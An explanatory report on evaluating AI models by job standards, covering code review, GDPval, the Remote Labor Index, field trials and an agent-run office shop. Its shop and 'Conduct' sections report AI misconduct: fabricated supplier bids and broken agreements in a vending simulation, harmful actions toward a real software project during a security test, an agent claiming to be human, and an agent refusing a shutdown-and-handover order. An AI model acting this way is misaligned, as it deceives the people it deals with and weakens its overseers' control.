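Most benchmark questions have one right answer, but paid work has to satisfy someone, such as a client, an editor, or the colleague who will maintain the code. Several groups have therefore asked people to judge models' work by the standard of the job. The results range from a model beating physicians at diagnosis to a model failing five in six freelance projects. Much of the difference comes from which tasks the researchers chose and what they counted as good enough.

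### Code that passes the tests and code a maintainer would accept

Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes go into an open-source project. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, written by five models. The patches addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark OpenAI abandoned because of memorized solutions and faulty tests. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's projects and reviewed the patches much as they would in ordinary work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

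METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that people had written for the same problems and that the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably about details on which maintainers differ.

If maintainers turn down a third of good human work, a raw acceptance rate makes a model look worse than it is. METR therefore divided each model's rate by the human one:

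adjusted acceptance = raw acceptance / 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' raw acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their score on the automated tests, and their adjusted rate was 24.2 points below it. Those two gaps imply roughly these averages:

| | Pass the automated tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, adjusted |
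|---|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Models' patches | about 58% | about 23% | about 33% |

The human baseline is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is too large for it to explain.

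Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about style. An employer who looked only at acceptance rates would have missed that improvement.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The gap between working and acceptable code may help explain why experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in an earlier METR trial.

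FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, grades patches by the maintainers' standards. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers of 36 projects helped write 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer listed criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning they would refuse a patch that failed any of them. Software tests check the criteria they can, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

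One task asks the programmer to send every warning message through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line of long warnings through it and sent the remaining lines the old way. The output looks the same for now, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changes where the function sends its messages, only the first line of each long warning will go to the new place. The maintainer had classed this flaw as a blocker.

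In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October, with larger tasks and stricter criteria.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The models' scores are also further apart on the harder version. GPT-6 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by 5.8 points on the old version and leads by 16.5 on the new one. An employer with demanding work would therefore have learned little about that difference from the old scores.

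The share of acceptable patches is at least as high as these scores, and probably higher, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks on lesser criteria. The published results also don't include a score for human programmers. This matters because, given METR's 68%, a good programmer who doesn't know a maintainer's preferences might fail some of the blockers too.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, extended this kind of comparison well beyond programming. The researchers chose 44 occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mostly of computer work, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price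 quote for a prospective client. In another, a supervisor at an investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

The human baseline is an expert's own version of the work. Other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked the unlabeled versions, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. At launch, on a subset of 220 tasks, the judges rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than the expert's. The top score in February 2026 was GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI.

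A loss on GDPval can mean anything from a slightly plainer report to a dangerous mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts grade the GPT-5 work that had lost to an expert's. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the expert's. In 23% of the ratings, the new grader preferred the model's version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were catastrophic, which includes insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so up to about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and up to about 2% would have been catastrophic. The study did not grade the experts' own work this way, so there is no comparable human error rate.

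Those failures greatly reduce the time an employer can save. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. But someone has to review the result, which took 109 minutes, and redo the work if it isn't good enough. If *w* is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, then:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × expert's time

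For GPT-5, with *w* at 0.39, this comes to about 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes, only 11% less than the expert needs alone. If *w* were 0.74 and the other figures stayed the same, it would be about 219 minutes. The calculation does not account for catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

GDPval also leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. None of its tasks depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software, or knowing things nobody has written down. Each request contains all the context the model needs. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

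Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on GDPval tasks. Brand and Burnham explain that its version uses an AI judge to compare models with one another, not with the experts' work. Leading that ranking therefore doesn't show that a model matches a professional.

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 207 past projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added others from elsewhere, ending with 240. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The projects include product animations, floor plans, musical arrangements and web games. They took people 28.9 hours on average and had a median price of $200.

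Three human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the majority decides. A project counts as automated if the AI's version meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, partly because most of the early work was clearly bad. Some agents submitted corrupt files, and one delivered a video lasting 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

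The best agent at launch in October 2025, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the best result was about six times as high, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

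Both the Center's page and Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, now list Fable 5 at 15.8%, equivalent to about 38 of the 240 projects. If the projects are a random sample of such work, the true rate is probably between 12% and 21%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% in July.

Better models account for only part of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the original agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. In the July evaluation, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The newer setup probably better reflects what an employer could get, but the change makes the results from the two dates hard to compare.

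The Center also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human ones. It tuned the judge to match the 3.3% of projects that people had accepted from four earlier models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished, which a judge would notice only by opening the file. GPT-4o had made the same kind of mistake when it gave high marks to the Polish legal judgments. The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help an employer choose between two agents but not decide whether either is good enough.

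### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Claude Opus 4.6 had the top Remote Labor Index score, 4%, in the same month that GPT-5.2 Pro had a score of 74% on GDPval. Someone who had read only the benchmarks' descriptions would not expect so large a gap, since both compare AI work with that of experienced professionals.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their jobs | Mostly real projects that freelancers had completed |
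| Typical work | Research and writing | Design, 3D models, video and audio |
| Typical files | Office documents | Multimedia files |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Rule for success | An expert prefers the AI's version or calls it a tie | Most judges find the AI's version at least as good and think a client would accept it |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later result | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

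Evidence is mixed on whether models do worse on tasks that take people longer. Brand and Burnham give task length as one of two reasons for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval supports this explanation, because models did best there on tasks that take people less than two hours and worse on longer ones. But the Center for AI Safety later found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index were flat or rose slightly with human working time. Agents can finish some long coding projects in minutes, yet cannot transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person would write down quickly. APEX-Agents, a third benchmark in Brand and Burnham's review, is also evidence against this explanation. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take experts about two hours, but the best score in February 2026 was only 30%. The tasks were designed to be hard for models, with irrelevant files placed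 among the useful ones.

The type of work probably matters most. The early successes on the Remote Labor Index included report writing, data retrieval, and image and audio work, and the first two resemble much of GDPval. The models did poorly on work such as architecture and game design, where they had to look at or listen to what they had made and correct it. The score is also lower because the index leaves out work that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, which is one of the things agents do best. The 15.8% therefore does not estimate the share of all remote work that an agent can do.

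The benchmarks' different criteria for success may widen the gap further. A mediocre deliverable can win on GDPval if the expert's version is worse, but the Remote Labor Index also requires that a client would accept it. Judging the same deliverables under both criteria would show how much this difference matters.

GDPval is therefore more relevant to an insurance office, and the Remote Labor Index to a video studio. In both benchmarks, the agent gets one set of instructions and delivers once, so no client changes the brief halfway through. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded tutoring, project management and other work with people from the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham expect that even models with near-perfect scores would change jobs more than replace them, with workers spending less time producing documents and more time assigning tasks and checking results.

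### Diagnosis as an interactive task

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 required the AI to find out what it needed to know. In simulated cases, Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians could ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI gives the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence*:

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
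|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the hard cases. The system's lead is too large to dismiss, and it came on the task many people would consider the core of a doctor's job. GPT-5's trouble with shortened requests on GDPval did not reflect a general inability of AI systems to seek missing information.

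The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice than the journal cases. Journals choose cases because they are unusual, and a generalist would normally send such a patient to a specialist, so the 36% is weak evidence of how well the specialist would do. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also publishes the answers to its cases, and a model may have trained on the older ones. The system still led by 33 points on the emergency cases.

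A hospital could reasonably take this as strong evidence that the system would be useful for suggesting diagnoses. It is weaker evidence about duties the simulation left out, such as examining a frightened patient or deciding how long to wait before operating. A physician's other training covers these duties, just as it covers what licensing exams leave out, but the hospital would have to test the AI system on each one.

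### Quality from one run to the next

A model may do a task well once and badly the next time. Most scores so far are averages, which don't show this variation. They also don't show how serious the errors are, because a misspelled heading and a deleted database count the same under pass-or-fail scoring.

Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, compared a language model with statisticians on one demanding task. In a 2016 competition, teams of statisticians each wrote a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets they were not allowed to see. The organizers had generated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Perrett and colleagues gave the competition's instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and collected 20 programs.

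Three of the 20 programs did not run. Eight had errors about as small as those of middle-ranking human entries, though none matched the best. Four did worse, and the remaining five were badly wrong. In the two worst, the typical error was more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome. For comparison, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large. These two results raise the average error of the 17 working programs to about 19 billion standard deviations, which is not representative of any of the other 15. The nine original human entries were much closer together.

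The eight respectable programs all used an existing software package for the difficult statistics, while many of the bad ones implemented a method from scratch and contained conceptual mistakes. An employer could probably have removed much of the variation by telling the model to use the package. Perrett and colleagues reply that giving this instruction would take a statistician, who would then deserve part of the credit.

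The comparison somewhat favors the humans. Each human entry was the finished work of a team that chose to compete, while each of the model's programs was a first attempt. An agent can also test its program on invented data without a statistician's help, which would reveal whether the program fails to run or is wrong by billions. A person can catch the largest errors most easily. The four programs that were merely worse than the human entries might do more damage in an office, because their results would look plausible. The study covers only one task and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

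Newer models can be much steadier on more routine work. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September on 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. It passed 58 of 63 runs, which is three runs per task, and passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. The one task it never passed accounts for three of the five failures, so only one or two other tasks had mixed results. The same data therefore give three success rates:

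| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks passed at least once | 95% |
| Runs passed | 92% |
| Tasks passed every time | 86% or 90% |

If failures had been random, with every run having a 92% chance of success, the model would have passed only about 78% of the tasks all three times (0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92). Instead, the failures were concentrated in one task. This is easier for an employer to manage, because a person can take over the work a model always fails at, whereas the same number of failures spread at random would require someone to check everything.

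Some benchmarks now report this variation. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 long software tasks on which each model gets five runs, and the site shows the best, worst and average of the five. The worst run is a better guide for an employer who will use the first result without checking it.

### A job interview for a model

Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, has proposed that organizations give a model a "job interview" by trying it on their own tasks. Some companies already do something similar. In *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's promotional account of its customer Cognition, Cognition's Silas Alberti says the company's best engineers use each new model for a real day of work and ask whether they would keep the code. "We trust no eval," says Alberti, who also helped create FrontierCode.

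A local trial has advantages over a public benchmark. The model works with the instructions, files and tools it would have on the job, and the people who would use the results judge them. If the tasks have never left the company, the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. A trial can also rule out an unsuitable model quickly. An employer doesn't need a larger sample to reject a model that gets eight of ten ordinary invoices wrong.

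Success is harder to interpret, because a model that does ten out of ten tasks well could still fail 26% of the time in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Small trials are also unreliable for choosing between models. If one model does 90% of such tasks acceptably and another does 70%, the worse model will do at least as well as the better one in about 19% of trials with ten tasks each. Running the same ten tasks five times would show how consistent each model is, but it would not substitute for running 50 different tasks, because repeating an unrepresentative set doesn't make it representative.

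METR's study suggests an easy improvement: mix in some work that staff have already done, and have the reviewers judge everything without knowing whether staff or the model produced it. Suppose they accept 15 of the model's 25 letters and 17 of 25 letters that the company has already sent to customers. The model's 60% acceptance rate would look poor without the comparison, but it is 88% of the human rate, and the difference of two letters could easily be chance.

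Choosing the right tasks is harder. People tend to pick tasks they can assign in a single message and grade in a few minutes, such as summarizing a report. Real work also includes requests that make no sense until someone phones the client and files that turn out to be last year's version. An employer can include some of these problems in a trial by drawing tasks at random from recent work and supplying only what the employee had at the start. Even then, the trial will not show whether staff keep checking the model's work carefully after a hundred good results.

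## Field trials and observations of models at work

Field evidence is the most relevant kind for an employer because it includes how people use a model on the job. A trial on sampled tasks ends when someone grades the output, but results at work also depend on how well people explain what they need, check what they get and fit it into the rest of the job. Field evidence can describe a person working with a model or a model working alone, and good results for one do not establish good results for the other.

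### What job performance includes

Personnel psychologists usually divide job performance into three parts. Task performance is doing the work in the job description. Citizenship behavior is helping in ways the job description doesn't require, such as training a new colleague or warning another department about a problem. Counterproductive behavior, such as theft, bullying or falsifying records, harms the organization or the people in it.

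In 2002, Rotundo and Sackett had managers rate fictional employees who differed in task performance, helpfulness at work, and harmful conduct. Some managers gave the most weight to task performance, some to harmful conduct, and others weighted the two about equally. A dishonest employee who does excellent work may therefore get a poor rating.

An ability test mainly predicts task performance, and a work sample measures a small part of it. Neither gives an applicant much chance to help a colleague or steal from the employer. The expert comparisons of finished reports and code also covered only task performance. Employers learn about these other kinds of behavior from references, interviews and integrity tests, and later by supervising the people they hire.

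### Experienced programmers in early 2025

METR ran a randomized trial to find out whether AI tools make skilled programmers faster at their usual work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They listed the bugs and features they planned to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task.

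When they could use AI, the developers mostly worked with Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers calculated the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

They adjusted the result for task difficulty. The table converts each figure into the time for a task that would take an hour without AI.

| | Change in time | Time for a one-hour task |
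|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers were slower with AI but thought they had been faster. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated about 0.6 with the actual times, so they misjudged the effect of AI rather than time in general. An employer who only asks staff whether a tool saves time could therefore get the wrong answer.

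Tests of the models would also have suggested a speedup. Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* reports that the model came first on a programming benchmark with 64.9%, while a combination of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another model came second with 64.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have beaten more than half of the applicants on Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers.

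These scores describe the model alone, whereas the trial measured how much it helped experts. A developer who knows a project well may fix a bug faster than they could explain it to a model and correct the answer. Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also said the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Becker and colleagues consider these likely causes of the slowdown, along with the size of the projects and the developers' overoptimism about AI, but the study was too small to separate their effects reliably.

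They also had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for these projects but tended to leave out documentation or tests, or to break style rules. An expert who must finish the job may save little time even when the core is correct.

People who know less about the work may benefit more from AI help. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts tried to get a robot dog to perform a series of tasks. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the team with access to Claude Opus 4.1 did more of them, and faster. A comparison of two teams is weak evidence, but it agrees with METR's finding that AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best.

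### The 2026 follow-up

One participant in the 2025 trial rightly warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that it would be a mistake to keep citing the result three months later. In a second study, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
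|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speedup, although neither rules out a small slowdown. METR believes they probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

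Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 2 hours out of 10, or 20%. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the study covers only the other seven and finds a saving of half an hour, or about 7%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to estimate the missing benefit and arrived at a 20% speedup, using assumptions that deliberately favored a large one. Developers who ran several agents at once created a different problem. They often worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

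METR (2026) also published a survey in May in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026 and by 1.3 in March 2025. The March 2025 estimate falls within the months when METR's trial measured a slowdown, though the survey covered different people and asked about value as well as speed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

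AI appears to have slowed these experts in early 2025 and was probably speeding them up by the end of that year, though nobody has measured the speedup well. Neither study measures the effect of the models available in December 2026.

Field evidence goes out of date quickly because developers replace the models, other companies improve the tools, and workers learn what to delegate. A trial takes months, and the product may have changed before the results appear. Schmidt and Hunter could pool 85 years of hiring research because human applicants change far more slowly.

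### Medical decisions with a chatbot

People who know little about a subject have a different difficulty from METR's experts, in that they may not know which facts to give the model or which part of its answer matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Each participant read about one or two medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having each one at home. They listed the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action and listed the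 relevant conditions for each case.

The researchers also gave the full case descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at identifying conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. A health service that had seen only the models' score of 94.9% would have expected chatbot users to do better than the control group.

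The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below the rate when they were given the whole case. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left important details out of their first message, and only seven of those 16 added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

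More information was lost when people chose among the suggestions. A model mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were relevant. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Judging from the overall rates, users failed to give a correct final answer in about half of the conversations where a model had mentioned a relevant condition.

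Bean and colleagues then checked whether two common kinds of test could have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, chosen to match the conditions in the cases. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right.

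Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results on each case did not predict people's results. This is a reason for caution about Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which did so well on simulated cases. MAI-DxO can ask questions, which might prevent some of the failures they saw, but a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question.

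Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than those without. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. A hospital therefore cannot use a diagnostic system's accuracy to estimate how accurate its doctors will be when they use it.

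The participants in the Oxford trial were not ill, and a frightened patient might behave differently. Data collection ended in October 2024, so the trial does not measure how much people benefit from today's chatbots. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but higher exam scores alone would not show that they do.

### A shop run by Claude

In early 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers in the office chat system. People from Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, restocked the shop.

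Andon Labs had already built a test for much the same job. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But in one run, the model told an assistant to restock before the goods had arrived, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

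They did not test Sonnet 3.7. A forecast based on its predecessor would have predicted a profitable shop with some risk of a breakdown, but the real shop lost money. Claudius priced metal cubes below cost, gave away goods, and did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were receiving the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

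The simulation could not have revealed much of this. Its customers were an equation that linked sales to price, weather and the day of the week, so they could not ask for discounts as Anthropic's employees constantly did. The simulation did correctly indicate that breakdowns could happen. For about a day, Claudius claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" to run such a business.

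Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop improved in its second phase. The company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, added better tools for tracking costs and customers, and made the agent research prices and delivery times before answering requests. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together, and customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals, the results do not show how much the better models contributed.

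A second agent, appointed as the shop's chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered another employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

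Anthropic suspects that many of these failures came from training the models to be helpful. A chatbot that goes along with a user's request may get a good rating, but a shopkeeper also has to consider the owner. Performance also depended on the customers. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the agent, the reporters persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

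By June 2026, Andon Labs was using agents to run a store in San Francisco and a café in Sweden, with human staff. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's co-founder, Petersson, as doubting that people could run the vending machine much better. Petersson has an interest in the technology's success, and the article gives no profit figures. When about 25 *Fortune* journalists sent requests to another of the company's agents, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

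Models also look worse in Andon Labs' own newer simulation, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes as having dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a simulated year, and the best models have earned only a small fraction of that. An office vending machine is a simpler business, so Petersson could still be right about it, but an employer with a more complicated shop should not count on the same result.

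### Conduct

Money is also an incomplete measure of how well someone runs a business. In a competition between simulated vending businesses, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model made up supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. None of this counted against the model, because its score was the final balance. A human manager who did the same things would be judged a worse performer, even if the business made a profit.

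Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that a capable model had acted harmfully toward a real software project during a deliberately permissive security test.

Integrity tests give employers some warning of bad conduct by human workers. They ask about attitudes to dishonesty and sometimes about past offenses. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Van Iddekinge and colleagues estimated that these tests predict harmful behavior at work with a corrected validity of 0.32. The figure was much lower when evidence of misconduct came from employers' records instead of employees' own reports.

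Even that modest validity was measured in people, whose answers partly reflect lasting attitudes and past behavior. A model has no comparable personal history, and its answers to personality questionnaires have predicted its behavior poorly, so an employer has to find out what it does when cheating would help it finish a task.

The *Fortune* journalists tried a few such checks. They asked the agent to buy firearms and marijuana, and one of them sent a forged letter to make a request look officially approved. The agent refused, and it also refused when a journalist told it to shut down and hand control to a person. A shop manager could be right to reject that order from a stranger, but an employer would also need to know that the agent would obey it from someone entitled to give it.
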